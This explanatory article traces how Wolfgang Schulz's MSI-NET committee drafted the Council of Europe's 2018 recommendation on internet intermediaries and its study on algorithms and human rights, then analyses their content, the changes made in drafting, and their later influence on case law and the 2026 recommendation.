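# Wolfgang Schulz, HIIG and the Council of Europe's standards on internet intermediaries and algorithms

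## Wolfgang Schulz and the committee he chaired

Wolfgang Schulz is a German media lawyer who chaired the Council of Europe's Committee of Experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET) in 2016 and 2017. The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based organisation that protects human rights in its member states, of which there were 47 at the time, and is separate from the European Union. An internet intermediary is a company or body that connects users, or that hosts, transmits, finds or ranks other people's content. Examples are access providers, search engines and social networks. MSI-NET produced a draft recommendation to governments on the roles and responsibilities of intermediaries, which the Council of Europe adopted in March 2018 as CM/Rec(2018)2, and a study, *Algorithms and Human Rights*, published the same month.

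Schulz has spent most of his career in Hamburg. He studied law and journalism there, has taught at the university's law faculty since 1997 and joined the board of the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute, in 2001. The institute's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz* page, last updated on 24 September 2026, lists him as its scientific director and as professor of media law and public law, a post the university and the institute fill jointly. Since February 2012 he has also been a director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. HIIG's *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr* gives his title as research director, and according to HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute*, he and Thomas Schildhauer form the executive board of the foundation that governs HIIG.

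Since 2014 he has held a UNESCO chair on freedom of communication and information, also in Hamburg. He still held all of these posts in late 2026, but was about to leave another post, as chair of the German UNESCO Commission's expert committee on communication. He led his last session on 19 November, and Julia Pohle takes over on 1 January 2027, according to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *UNESCO-Fachausschuss „Kommunikation und Information“ am HBI* (2026).

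### The legal ground rules

The European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention") binds every member state, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it. Three of its articles matter for intermediaries. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence, which the Court interprets as covering personal data. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and pass on information. A state may restrict it only by law, for a legitimate aim, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society. Article 13 entitles anyone whose Convention rights have been violated to an effective remedy before a national authority.

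The Convention binds states, not companies such as Facebook. It affects companies indirectly, because states have a positive obligation to protect people's rights, including against private parties, as well as a duty not to violate those rights themselves. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), somebody had placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a twelve-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the author. Although no official had done anything to the boy, the Court found that Finland had violated Article 8.

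Under limited liability, an intermediary is liable for its users' content only if it knows that the content is illegal and fails to act. In the European Union the rule dates from the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. Its defenders argue that it protects speakers as much as companies, because a company that risks punishment for every post will delete anything doubtful. The Court's case law on intermediary liability was unsettled when MSI-NET began. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the Court had accepted that Estonia could hold a news portal liable for readers' hateful comments, even though the portal removed them on the day it received a complaint. But in February 2016 it ruled in favour of two Hungarian websites that had been held liable for comments that were merely rude.

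Companies themselves had a softer standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and both should offer remedies when those rights are violated.

A Council of Europe recommendation is not legally binding, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. But the Council's executive body can ask governments what they have done about it, and campaigners, legislators and judges can quote it. In *Delfi*, the European Court of Human Rights included an earlier recommendation, on "a new notion of media", among the materials it considered. A recommendation can therefore affect how the Court reads the European Convention on Human Rights, which is binding, but is not guaranteed to.

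### A mandate from governments

The Committee of Ministers, the executive body in which all member governments sit, commissions and adopts recommendations. Below it is the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI), where each government has one vote. The CDMSI supervises the small expert committees that draft the recommendations.

MSI-NET received its instructions in December 2015. The Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET)* (2015) sets out two tasks: to draft a recommendation on internet intermediaries, and to write a study of how automated data processing, especially by algorithms, affects human rights and what regulation might follow. The experts were to build on existing Council of Europe standards and the Court's case law. The Council of Europe's *Terms of Reference 2016-2017* (2015) lists the same two items among the CDMSI's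 own duties, so governments had decided to treat algorithms as a human rights question before Schulz or any other expert joined the committee. The committee had modest resources: four two-day meetings, €34,500 a year to pay for them, and two half-time posts in the secretariat.

The secretariat then narrowed the questions further. Ten days before the first meeting it finished an issue paper, which the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016) reproduces. The paper suggested speaking times of an hour for the definition of an intermediary, ninety minutes each for freedom of expression, privacy, liability and procedural guarantees, and two hours, the longest slot, for algorithms. On algorithms, the secretariat asked whether people affected by automated decisions learn of the consequences, who is responsible for such decisions, and whether the experts should concentrate on particular uses such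 as predictive policing. It also listed "human rights impact assessment", a check on how a law or product may affect people's rights. Because civil servants had put these ideas on the agenda before the first meeting, it is harder to trace any of them to a particular scholar on the committee.

### Thirteen members and their guests

The CDMSI designated seven of the thirteen members as government representatives, and the Council of Europe's Secretary General appointed the other six as independent experts. The participant lists do not show who held which kind of seat. Only five members, from Germany, Latvia, Russia, Slovenia and Switzerland, worked for a ministry or public agency, so at least two of the government representatives worked elsewhere. Six members were academics: Schulz, Julia Hörnle, Matthias Kettemann, Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, Dirk Voorhoof and Ben Wagner. The other two were Karmen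 Turk, a lawyer from Tallinn, and Bertrand de La Chapelle, who ran the Internet & Jurisdiction project in Paris. Internet & Jurisdiction's *I&J Executive Director Participates in Finalization of Council of Europe Draft Recommendation* (2017) confirms that the Secretary General appointed de La Chapelle. The Secretary General very probably appointed Schulz too, since Germany already had a federal official on the committee.

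Two members served as rapporteurs, who in Council of Europe committees draft a text and revise it after each discussion. Kettemann, then a postdoctoral researcher in Frankfurt, drafted the Recommendation. Wagner, who directed a centre for internet and human rights at the university in Frankfurt an der Oder, drafted the study and changed employer twice before it was finished. Other members offered to help each of them in a small working group. The lists show neither man with a post at HIIG or the Hans-Bredow-Institut.

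Guests could attend and speak but not vote. Article 19, a London civil society organisation that defends free expression, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Brussels umbrella of digital rights groups, each came to three of the four meetings. Aleksandra Kuczerawy, a researcher on intermediary liability at Leuven, attended all four, and a lawyer from the European Commission attended all but the first.

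Internet companies were mostly absent from the committee's meetings. Facebook, Google and Twitter all sent apologies for the first, as did EuroISPA, the association of European internet providers, which the secretariat had tentatively scheduled to give a presentation. The members called for more participation from intermediaries. In September 2016 EuroISPA and someone from Facebook's Dublin office attended, but Google and Twitter sent apologies again. The lists for both 2017 meetings include no internet companies. This is a real gap for a text about what these firms owe their users, and it means that civil society groups were the most consistent outside participants. The firms did have another channel to the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a separate partnership with them in the same period. The two sides exchanged formal letters in November 2017.

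### Four meetings and a summer consultation

At the first meeting, on 17 and 18 March 2016, the members elected Schulz chair and Turk vice-chair and named the two rapporteurs. They agreed to work on both texts in parallel. After a long debate about who counts as an intermediary, they decided to start with a broad and neutral definition.

First drafts of both texts were ready for the committee's meeting on 29 and 30 September 2016. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016), the members wanted other Council of Europe committees and outside stakeholders to comment before either text became final, and they asked the secretariat to propose dates. EuroISPA had written human rights guidelines for internet providers with the Council of Europe in 2008, and it preferred to combine their update with the new Recommendation.

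At the third meeting, on 27 and 28 March 2017, the members unanimously re-elected Schulz and Turk until the end of the year, as the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017) notes. They also scheduled the consultation on the draft Recommendation for the summer. Kettemann's text would first go round the members once more in writing. The study would not go to consultation, but the CDMSI's delegates could send comments on it, and MSI-NET would finish it in September.

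The CDMSI approved the timetable in June. The consultation drew 23 sets of detailed comments from member states, treaty committees, civil society and academics. CISAC (2017), the international confederation of authors' societies, sent its comments on 24 August. It accepted that the draft was right to protect users but said the text tended to neglect creators' fundamental rights. A committee of free-speech and privacy specialists might not have raised this kind of objection by itself.

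On 18 and 19 September 2017 the members reviewed a draft into which Kettemann and the secretariat had incorporated the comments. They accepted most of the amendments, made further changes, mainly to the procedures for restricting content and handling complaints, and declared the draft final. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017), the members also decided at this last session to end the study with concrete proposals for governments and a call for more work by the Council of Europe.

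Governments sent in further comments on MSI-NET's final draft of the Recommendation that autumn, which led to amendments, and the CDMSI changed the text again at its meeting of 5 to 8 December before approving it. According to the Council of Europe's *13th meeting of Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2017), the CDMSI sent the Recommendation up for adoption but only "took note" of the study, without approving it, and assigned the study's subject to a new expert committee on automated data processing and artificial intelligence. At the same meeting, the delegates elected Thomas Schneider, the Swiss member of MSI-NET, as their next chair. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 7 March 2018. In *Council Of Europe Adopts Guidelines On Role Of Internet Intermediaries*, New (2018) counted some 60 detailed obligations and suggestions for governments in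 the Recommendation.

### What the chair did

Schulz's documented role was procedural. He chaired the committee throughout its existence and opened both of its 2017 meetings. After each meeting, the secretariat sent its draft report to him and Turk before the other members saw it, so Schulz had the chance to correct the minutes.

In September 2016 the members decided that Schulz would also represent the committee's work outside Strasbourg, at the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly United Nations conference on internet policy. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe* (2017) describes a session there on 18 December 2017, ten days after the CDMSI had approved the text. Schulz moderated, Turk explained the draft, and this time Facebook and Google attended. Google's speaker was Marco Pancini, who had sent his apologies to both 2016 meetings. Turk had also presented the two drafts to the CDMSI in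 June 2017, according to the Council of Europe's *12th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society* (2017). A year earlier the committee's secretary, Elvana Thaçi, had given the progress report.

None of the four meeting reports attributes a position on either text to Schulz. This is hard to interpret, because the reports hardly ever attribute an opinion to an individual member. They usually refer to "the MSI-NET" or "the Committee", and mention even the rapporteurs only as presenting a draft. A chair can also steer a discussion a good deal through the order of business and the summing-up without this showing in such minutes. The reports therefore don't establish whether Schulz shaped both texts or mostly kept the meetings on schedule.

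All four lists identify Schulz as a professor at the University of Hamburg and the Hans-Bredow-Institut. None includes HIIG next to his name, although he had been a director there for four years when the committee first met.

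## What the Recommendation asks of states and companies

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2* (2018) addresses only governments, even where it deals with companies. Part 1 of its guidelines covers the obligations of states, and part 2 covers the responsibilities of intermediaries "that States should aim to ensure". The guidelines are split this way because the Convention binds only states, so part 2 is based on the UN Guiding Principles instead. A platform that ignores part 2 therefore breaks no Council of Europe rule. Its government would first have to write part 2's standards into national law or get companies to adopt them through self-regulation.

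The six quoted words were added late. In MSI-NET's last draft, which the Council of Europe printed with the minutes of the September 2017 meeting, the heading of part 2 mentioned only the companies' responsibilities.

The Recommendation defines intermediaries by what they do. Its preamble describes functions ranging from connecting users to handling payments, and says that one company may perform several at once. Each function has its own duties. A newspaper is a publisher when it publishes an article and an intermediary when it hosts readers' comments below it. A video platform that stores users' clips, ranks them and produces its own series has limited liability for the clips, some further duties for the ranking, and a publisher's full responsibility for the series. MSI-NET chose this approach at its September 2016 meeting, according to the Council of Europe's report.

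### Limits on governments

Under paragraph 1.1.1, a public authority needs a basis in law for any request to an intermediary that interferes with users' rights, and the interference has to be necessary and proportionate. States should also not pressure intermediaries "through non-legal means". The Recommendation does not define such pressure, but a minister privately threatening a company with new taxes unless it deletes certain posts would be a clear case.

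Under paragraph 1.3.2, an authority should obtain an order from a court, or from an independent administrative body whose decisions a court can review, before it demands that an intermediary restrict access to content. It doesn't need an order if the content is illegal whatever the context, as with images of child sexual abuse, or if the case calls for quick action under the conditions of Article 10. The exception for quick action is fairly loose because the paragraph contains no test of urgency.

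Several other rules concern incentives. According to the Council of Europe's report, the members agreed at their March 2017 meeting to reaffirm limited liability. Paragraph 1.3.7 does so and adds conditions for the notices that make companies aware of illegal content. Notice procedures should not encourage companies to delete legal material, for example by setting very short deadlines. A state should assess whether content is legal before sending such a notice itself. Paragraph 1.3.6 applies the same reasoning to penalties, since disproportionate fines are likely to make companies remove lawful posts to be safe.

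Paragraph 1.3.5 rules out any general monitoring obligation, whether a state imposes it directly or indirectly. States should also avoid requests and joint schemes with industry that may lead to general monitoring in practice.

For companies that select and rank content as well as store it, paragraph 1.3.9 recommends a "graduated and differentiated" approach. Under this approach, states should set duties according to the intermediary's role in producing and spreading content, including through algorithms, and should protect pluralism as they do so. The paragraph does not list these duties, so governments have a lot of freedom in choosing them.

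### Responsibilities of companies

Part 2 applies to intermediaries of every size, but their precautions should increase with the harm a service can do and its importance for people's rights (2.1.2). Companies should regularly carry out human rights impact assessments of their products and policies, and act on the findings (2.1.4). States should likewise assess the human rights impact of laws on intermediaries before passing them (1.1.4).

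Companies may restrict content under their own policies if those policies are clear and transparent (2.1.3). They should publish meaningful information about their algorithms, including those that personalise search results or news. This information should cover which data the algorithms process, by what criteria and for what purpose (2.2.3). Companies need not publish source code, which would probably be less useful to most readers.

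Paragraph 2.3.5, on automated moderation, describes filters as "useful" for stopping specific items that a company has already restricted from reappearing. Because filters can judge context only to a limited extent, companies should assess their effect on human rights and ensure human review "where appropriate". The company decides when review is appropriate, which weakens the safeguard considerably.

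Users and other affected people should have access to a complaints system that is easy to use, affordable and quick, and that provides an impartial and independent review (2.5.1 and 2.5.2). Outcomes can include an explanation, a correction, an apology or compensation. Companies should not use their terms of service to force users into arbitration or a foreign court (2.5.4), and people should be able to go to a national court at any point.

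### A police request and a filter

Suppose a police unit asks a platform to remove a post with a video of a violent protest, because the police believe the caption incites further violence. The platform deletes the post under its own rule against violent content. A filter then blocks every copy of the video, including one in a television station's news report.

The police need a legal basis for their request. Unless the case is truly urgent, they should also get an order from a court or independent authority before they demand removal. The exception for content that is illegal in any context does not apply here, because whether a caption incites violence depends on context.

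But paragraph 1.3.7 allows for notices from the state, which are not orders. A notice alerts the platform to alleged illegality, and a platform that knows of illegal content and does nothing can lose its protection from liability. The police can therefore put real pressure on the platform without going to a judge, a problem the 2018 text does not resolve.

The platform may delete the post because paragraph 2.1.3 accepts a company's own content rules. Deleting it does not make the platform liable for the other posts it hosts (1.3.3). The platform should notify the uploader and explain the restriction, unless this would interfere with an ongoing investigation (2.3.3), and should include the police request in its transparency report (2.2.4). LINX, a London-based internet exchange whose members are network operators, reads paragraph 1.1.1 more strictly and thinks authorities should avoid asking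 companies to remove content under their terms of service. That is a reasonable reading of the ban on non-legal pressure, although the paragraph does not mention terms of service.

Because the platform deleted the post under its own terms and not on a state order, the uploader also cannot rely on paragraph 1.3.3, which obliges the state to ensure redress when a company acts on such an order. The uploader has to use the platform's complaints system, where restoring the post is one possible remedy (1.5.2), or go to court. The uploader could still bring a claim against the police under paragraph 1.5.1, which covers all alleged violations of Convention rights, but would first have to find out that the police were involved.

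Blocking the news report is a mistake because, under paragraph 2.3.5, a block on identical content should not prevent its legitimate use in other contexts, such as reporting on a protest. Human review could have caught the mistake. The station can also complain, since the remedies in part 2 cover every affected party. Paragraph 1.3.5 does not prevent the platform from installing the filter voluntarily. But if the police had asked for the filter, they would have come close to demanding general monitoring, because a filter has to check every upload to find the copies.

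### What changed in drafting

Kettemann's thorough revision of February 2017 left out some of the boldest rules in his first draft of September 2016. One was a ban on data localisation laws, which force companies to store data inside a country.

| Subject | September 2016 | February 2017 | Adopted text, March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | A right inherent in freedom of expression (1, 1.4) | A "precondition" for exercising Convention rights online (2) | A "precondition" (preamble, 1) |
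| Companies' own content rules | Companies should not restrict more speech than the law requires (1.12) | Companies may apply their own policies, with safeguards (2.3.3) | Companies may apply their own policies or codes of ethics (2.1.3) |
| Data localisation | States may not require it (5.4) | No rule | No rule |
| Removal orders | Court order needed for blocking by access providers; notice enough for "manifestly unlawful" content on platforms (2.7, 2.8) | States should seek an order from a court or independent authority (1.3.4) | States should obtain an order, with named exceptions (1.3.2) |
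| Monitoring | States should neither require nor encourage systematic monitoring in certain cases (2.12, 2.13) | States should not require it; companies should not generally do it either (1.3.8, 2.3.1) | States should not impose a general obligation (1.3.5) |

The changes on access, company policies and localisation were in place by February 2017, months before the public consultation and the governments' last amendments. None of the meeting reports explains why they were made. Governments had some chance to influence the revision, since the CDMSI discussed the first draft in late 2016 and stressed that companies had duties as well as states. But the report of its guidance mentions none of the three points. The first draft was inconsistent about company policies. Paragraph 2.4 allowed companies to check posts against their own terms, while paragraph 1.12 discouraged any restriction beyond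 the law.

The first draft called internet access a "right", which would have obliged states to guarantee it to their citizens. The adopted text calls it only a "precondition" for using rights online, a claim that is hard to dispute and commits governments to much less.

The text changed further after September 2017, when it passed from the committee to the governments. MSI-NET's last draft required a court or independent authority to authorise all surveillance involving intermediaries, but the adopted text requires only "effective external oversight" (1.4.4). The named exceptions to the rule on removal orders were added at this stage, as was the description of filters as "useful"; the committee had mentioned only filters' limits. Companies' duty to report content to the police was extended from serious crimes under international law to serious crimes in general (2.3.6). Most of these edits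 gave states more discretion, but the ban on non-legal pressure became broader. The committee's version had covered only informal means of getting around legal proceedings.

### Reception and use in court

EDRi, which had attended most of MSI-NET's meetings, called the Recommendation "a step in the right direction" in a statement that appeared in EUbusiness' *Council of Europe takes world-leading step towards protecting online rights* (2018). It quoted paragraph 1.1.1 as the standard for European democracies. EDRi was partly praising its own work, since it thanked the Council of Europe for including its comments. It conceded that the text was "not perfect" but did not name a fault.

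CISAC's complaint about creators' rights may have had some effect. The preamble of the September 2017 draft, unlike the February one, mentions intellectual property among the rights that the internet has made harder to protect. But the minutes do not link the change to CISAC.

A more basic objection is that the category of "intermediary" may be too broad, because it includes both a small web host and YouTube. In *Google LLC and Others v. Russia*, decided on 8 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights considered very heavy fines that Russian courts had imposed on Google. Google had refused to remove YouTube content, including political videos, and had not restored advertising income to a channel owned by a sanctioned oligarch. The Court found a violation of freedom of expression (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Russia*, 2025). Judge Pavli agreed with the result but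 went further in a separate opinion. According to the case-law blog Strasbourg Observers (2025), he argued that major platforms are "key gatekeepers" and not "mere" intermediaries. His argument, if right, would support the objection, although he was not writing about the Recommendation.

The Council of Europe has since defended the category of intermediary in the explanatory memorandum to its *Online Safety and Empowerment of Users and Content Creators* (2026). The memorandum accepts that platforms influence what people see in ways comparable to media, but maintains that they are still intermediaries because they lack a publisher's editorial responsibility for each item and are generally not liable for it. It says they nevertheless have duties because of the way they manage and rank content. This answers the objection only if those duties are strict enough for the largest companies, and paragraph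 1.3.9 of the 2018 Recommendation left that to each government.

The same judgment provides the best evidence that the Recommendation has had an effect in court. In paragraph 79, which the memorandum quotes, the Court held that intermediaries have duties of care when they "play a curatorial or editorial role, including through the use of algorithms". Paragraph 1.3.9 of the Recommendation contains exactly these words. MSI-NET's last draft had a slightly different phrase, so the match is with the version that governments adopted. A coincidence over twelve words is very unlikely, so the Court probably took them from the Recommendation. The Court added that the duties may increase with the reach of the content. The non-binding Recommendation of 2018 thus seems to have influenced the interpretation of the Convention.

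### The Digital Services Act and the 2026 recommendation

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, resembles the Recommendation in many ways. It keeps limited liability and bars states from imposing general monitoring. Platforms must give users reasons for removing their posts and may not leave decisions on complaints to software alone. They must also explain the main criteria they use to recommend content. Unlike the Recommendation, the Act binds companies directly, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

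These similarities do not establish that the EU copied the Recommendation, because the rules on liability and monitoring in both texts could have come from the E-Commerce Directive. The EU knew of MSI-NET's work, since the Commission had sent a lawyer to its meetings, but this does not show that the EU borrowed from it. LINX calls Council of Europe recommendations "very influential" in EU law and policy, without giving an example.

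The Recommendation is stricter than the Act on police requests. The Act lets administrative authorities issue removal orders even if they are not independent. A police unit can also become a "trusted flagger", whose notices platforms must handle first.

EU law's influence on the Council of Europe's standards is better documented than the reverse. On 8 April 2026 the Committee of Ministers adopted a new recommendation on online safety, CM/Rec(2026)4. Its memorandum refers repeatedly to the Digital Services Act, for instance as a model for defining the largest platforms by their number of users. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that both the Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act had inspired the text. Lacourt (2026) notes in *Recommendation on online safety and empowerment of users and content creators* that a new expert committee, MSI-eSEC, drafted it under the CDMSI.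 Nicole Stellou of Greece chaired the committee's second meeting, according to the Council of Europe's report, and rapporteurs again prepared the text. The Council of Europe announced that the European Commission contributed as an observer to the last meeting, in October 2025.

The 2026 text keeps the 2018 Recommendation's definition of an intermediary and repeats its ban on general monitoring obligations almost word for word. Under paragraph 40, any law on content, liability or platform accountability that applies to intermediaries should be consistent with part 1 of the 2018 Recommendation. Paragraph 38 extends the ban on non-legal pressure to content creators and calls for an effective remedy against such pressure.

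The Recommendation also partly closes the gap in the police example. Under paragraph 49, a notice should not have the legal effect of an order merely because a public authority sent it. The memorandum acknowledges, however, that ignoring such a notice may still affect a platform's liability, so police pressure would be weaker but would not disappear.

Intermediaries keep their limited liability, with one significant change. In 2018, an intermediary risked liability once it knew that stored content was illegal. The 2026 Recommendation extends this to content the intermediary knows is "legally restricted", which also includes legal material subject to special rules, such as age limits or election silence. Companies could therefore be liable for a wider range of posts.

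The biggest additions concern how platforms work as systems. States should require "platforms of significant influence" to assess the risks of their design and rules, publish the results and reduce the risks they find (60 to 62). The 2018 text had recommended such assessments as a responsibility of companies. Researchers should get access to platform data (86). Users should be able to appeal important moderation decisions to an independent body outside the company (92), though states should exempt small platforms from this. In the police example, the television station could take its blocked report to such a body without going to court.

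## What the study found about algorithms and human rights

MSI-NET's other text, the Council of Europe's *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018), mostly describes problems and ends with nine general conclusions, whereas the Recommendation gives governments rules to follow. According to a note at the front, its opinions are those of the authors and not necessarily official policy. The experts finished writing in autumn 2017, so their statements about what software can and cannot do date from then.

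### Algorithms and the decisions around them

In the broadest sense, an algorithm is any series of steps for solving a problem, including a recipe. The experts considered only digital algorithms that affect the public at large, and mainly those that make decisions with consequences for human rights or prepare such decisions for a person to make. They left out software that runs factory machinery or does other routine work.

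The study identifies three important characteristics of algorithms. Automation means that software replaces people, usually because it works faster, handles more cases or promises fewer errors. Data analysis means looking for correlations in large data sets, often without knowing what causes them. Adaptability means that a program uses machine learning to derive new decision rules from data, which can make its results hard to predict even for the company or authority running it.

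The study's central claim is that "the decision-making processes around algorithms" need scrutiny, rather than "the algorithms themselves". One of its examples is Poland, where job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. The code would show how a person's answers led to a category, but not whether the clerk ever overruled the computer or whether the person could object. Researchers at the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, had found that the rules were not transparent and that practice differed from the declared goals.

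The experts gave several reasons for looking beyond the code. Bias can be hidden in the data, where inspecting the algorithm would miss it. Designers choose the training data and decide how to handle false alarms. An official who formally makes the decision may just "rubber stamp" the computer's proposal for lack of time, context or skills. For this reason the experts treated fully and partly automated decisions alike, and wrote that in neither case could a human give a reasoned argument for the result. That claim goes too far, since an official with enough time and the authority to disagree could well give reasons. But it is a fair warning that a decision signed by an official may still, in effect, be automated.

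### Evidence on three rights

Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair trial, including the presumption of innocence. The experts saw predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, as a threat to this right. Police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it occurred. If a program trained on them sends more patrols to the same districts, officers will make more arrests there, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast. The study refers to *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this with drug crime records from Oakland, California. The program repeatedly selected mostly poor and non-white districts, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more even across the city.

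The main evidence on risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, is *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Julia Angwin and her colleagues examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The study cites this as an investigation of parole software, but Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

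The study also leaves out the reply from Northpointe, the company that sold the software, that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both findings can be correct. If recorded reoffending rates differ between two groups, an imperfect score generally cannot have equal error rates for both groups and also indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for both. An auditor would therefore have to choose a standard of fairness first, and the study does not discuss which one to choose.

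The experts thought it premature to imagine software replacing judges. They cited a program that had predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 per cent accuracy, which they called relatively low. They worried most that overworked judges would in effect delegate decisions to such a system because it seemed objective. Better software would not remove this danger and might increase it, because judges would have more reason to trust the result.

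The study's discussion of freedom of expression is mainly about the automated removal of posts. Large platforms had often said that humans made all removal decisions, but the experts considered much of the process automated. If a state encourages a platform to remove "extremist" content voluntarily, instead of restricting it by law, the platform may delete posts that the state could not have banned under Article 10. The experts also said that algorithms could not detect irony or critical analysis. They were judging the filters of 2017, and the argument about legal basis does not depend on this point.

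The study's main figures come from the Internet Referral Unit of Europol, the European Union's police agency, which reports posts to platforms for removal. According to a Europol press release of July 2016, the unit processed 11,000 messages on 31 platforms in its first year, and the platforms removed 91.4 per cent of the content. This percentage does not measure how often the unit's referrals were right. The unit also referred posts that broke a platform's terms of service without necessarily being illegal, and the study does not report how many of the removed posts were lawful.

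The figures are also weak evidence about algorithms, because the study mentions only reported steps towards automating the referrals. They are better evidence of the influence police can have on platforms without a court order.

For the right to free elections, the experts relied on an experiment that Robert Bond and colleagues described in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012). On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed most of its adult American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. One small control group saw the reminder without the pictures, and another saw no reminder. The researchers checked a sample of users against public voting records. Users who saw their friends' pictures were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than those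 who saw no reminder, while the reminder without pictures had no measurable effect.

Bond and colleagues estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, 60,000 directly and 280,000 through friends influencing each other. The Council of Europe study took its figures from a law review article by Jonathan Zittrain, and the study's wording suggests that the 340,000 votes were in addition to the 60,000, when 340,000 is the total.

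The experiment measured whether people voted, not which party they supported. Facebook chose the recipients at random, so the choice should not have favoured either side. A platform could swing an election this way only if it showed the reminder mainly to one side's supporters and the race was close. The experiment therefore supports the experts' cautious claim that large platforms could "in principle" influence elections, but not their stronger suggestion that the candidate with the best technology for manipulating voters may win. They cited a newspaper article about the Brexit referendum for that suggestion, and conceded elsewhere that the role of such techniques in the 2016 US election was "heavily disputed". They also described the European evidence as mixed on filter bubbles, in which people see only what confirms their opinions.

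The other chapters cover privacy, freedom of assembly, effective remedies, discrimination, and social rights and public services.

### Why publishing the code is not enough

The experts thought companies were unlikely to publish their secret algorithms, because they regard their code as a trade secret and courts may agree. In January 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to make a credit agency disclose its scoring formula, although the claimant could find out which data the agency had used. Publication would also help people manipulate the system, and the code would soon be out of date, since Google changed its search algorithm hundreds of times a year. With machine learning, even the complete code may not explain a particular result, because the decision rules come from the data.

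The experts therefore proposed "effective transparency", meaning the disclosure of information that people can actually use. It could include:

- the variables in the calculation and the goal that the algorithm optimises;
- the training data, and the type and amount of data that the algorithm processes;
- the average result and how widely results vary.

A claimant assessed by job-centre software could learn whether age or childcare duties count, and whether the program is designed to promote lasting employment or reduce spending. This would be much more useful than thousands of lines of code. But a claimant put in the wrong category also needs an explanation of their own result. The experts recognised this need but did not show how to meet it for self-learning systems.

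Transparency also does not settle who is responsible for a mistake. The experts started from the principle that people can be accountable only for what they can control to some extent. The developer of a program may not know what a buyer will use it for. The buyer, such as a government department, may not understand how it works. The official who applies the result may have no realistic way to check it. Each of them can plausibly blame another, and the person affected doesn't know where to complain.

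The experts asked whether product liability should cover software but did not answer. The European Union has since decided that it should, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But its directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help someone who has only suffered discrimination or lost a benefit.

Audits and impact assessments are meant to deal with both problems. An auditor can test what a system does without publishing its code, and an assessment requires the organisation using the system to look for harm in advance. As a warning, the experts cited the diesel emissions scandal, in which a small piece of software in millions of cars deceived regulators who had not examined it. They also mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that could show a program obeys a rule without revealing the program. They did not say who should carry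 out audits or what should happen to a system that fails one.

### Restraint and the duty of states

Two statements in the study seem to contradict each other. The chapter on regulation argues for "regulatory restraint" at this stage, while the final chapter gives states responsibility for creating comprehensive and effective accountability mechanisms.

Restraint in regulating algorithms is compatible with requiring public authorities to assess a system before using it and to compensate people it has harmed, if the restraint applies only to rules about the code itself. The experts described such rules for slot machines in Australia and New Zealand, where manufacturers must submit their software to a regulator before selling a machine and a standard limits how much payouts may vary. They doubted that similar rules would work for the many changing uses of algorithms elsewhere.

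This works better for public authorities than for private companies. The experts asked for impact assessments "in all areas of public administration" but said only that companies "can" carry them out, even though most of the evidence on expression and elections concerns Facebook and Google. A government that followed the study would have firm advice for its own job centres but could offer the platforms mostly encouragement.

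The reasons for restraint also changed. In the first draft, *Draft Report on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms*, Wagner (2016) warned that regulating software development would be "a grave infringement of human rights", because people have a right to do research and to express themselves. He also pointed out that regulators knew little about algorithms. The final version keeps the second argument but reduces the first to a remark that regulation may raise human rights concerns. This makes the case for restraint temporary, since regulators can learn, but the experts did not say how much regulators would have to learn first.

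### Three drafts and nine conclusions

Wagner organised his first draft by uses of algorithms, with ten sections on subjects such as crime prevention, credit scoring, the workplace and cloud storage. He arranged the second draft, *Study on the Human Rights Dimensions of Algorithms* (2017), around individual rights, mostly following the articles of the Convention. According to the Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 3rd meeting* (2017), the members preferred this arrangement because it drew more attention to the rights at stake. They also asked for more concrete examples, a mention of positive effects, and adaptability as a characteristic.

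The new order made the study more useful to human rights lawyers but left less space for some subjects. Insurance and credit scoring had their own section in 2016 but appear only in passing in the final text, perhaps because no single article of the Convention covers them.

The committee changed its mind about recommendations. The first draft contained ten, most of them addressed to governments. The second had none, and Wagner wrote that its findings were not "calls for regulating the development of algorithms". In March 2017 the members agreed that the study should set out challenges and policy objectives but not develop "normative provisions". In September they decided to end it with concrete proposals after all. The Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 4th meeting* (2017) gives no reason. Some of the proposals had survived from 2016, but others had become weaker:

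| Subject | Recommendation of September 2016 | Conclusion in the final study |
|---|---|---|
| Systems used by public authorities | Full transparency, with all the information needed for an audit | Impact assessments before use; easily accessible explanations "encouraged" (2, 4) |
| Redress | Governments should consider complaint systems for consumers | Mechanisms for redress "should be encouraged" (2) |
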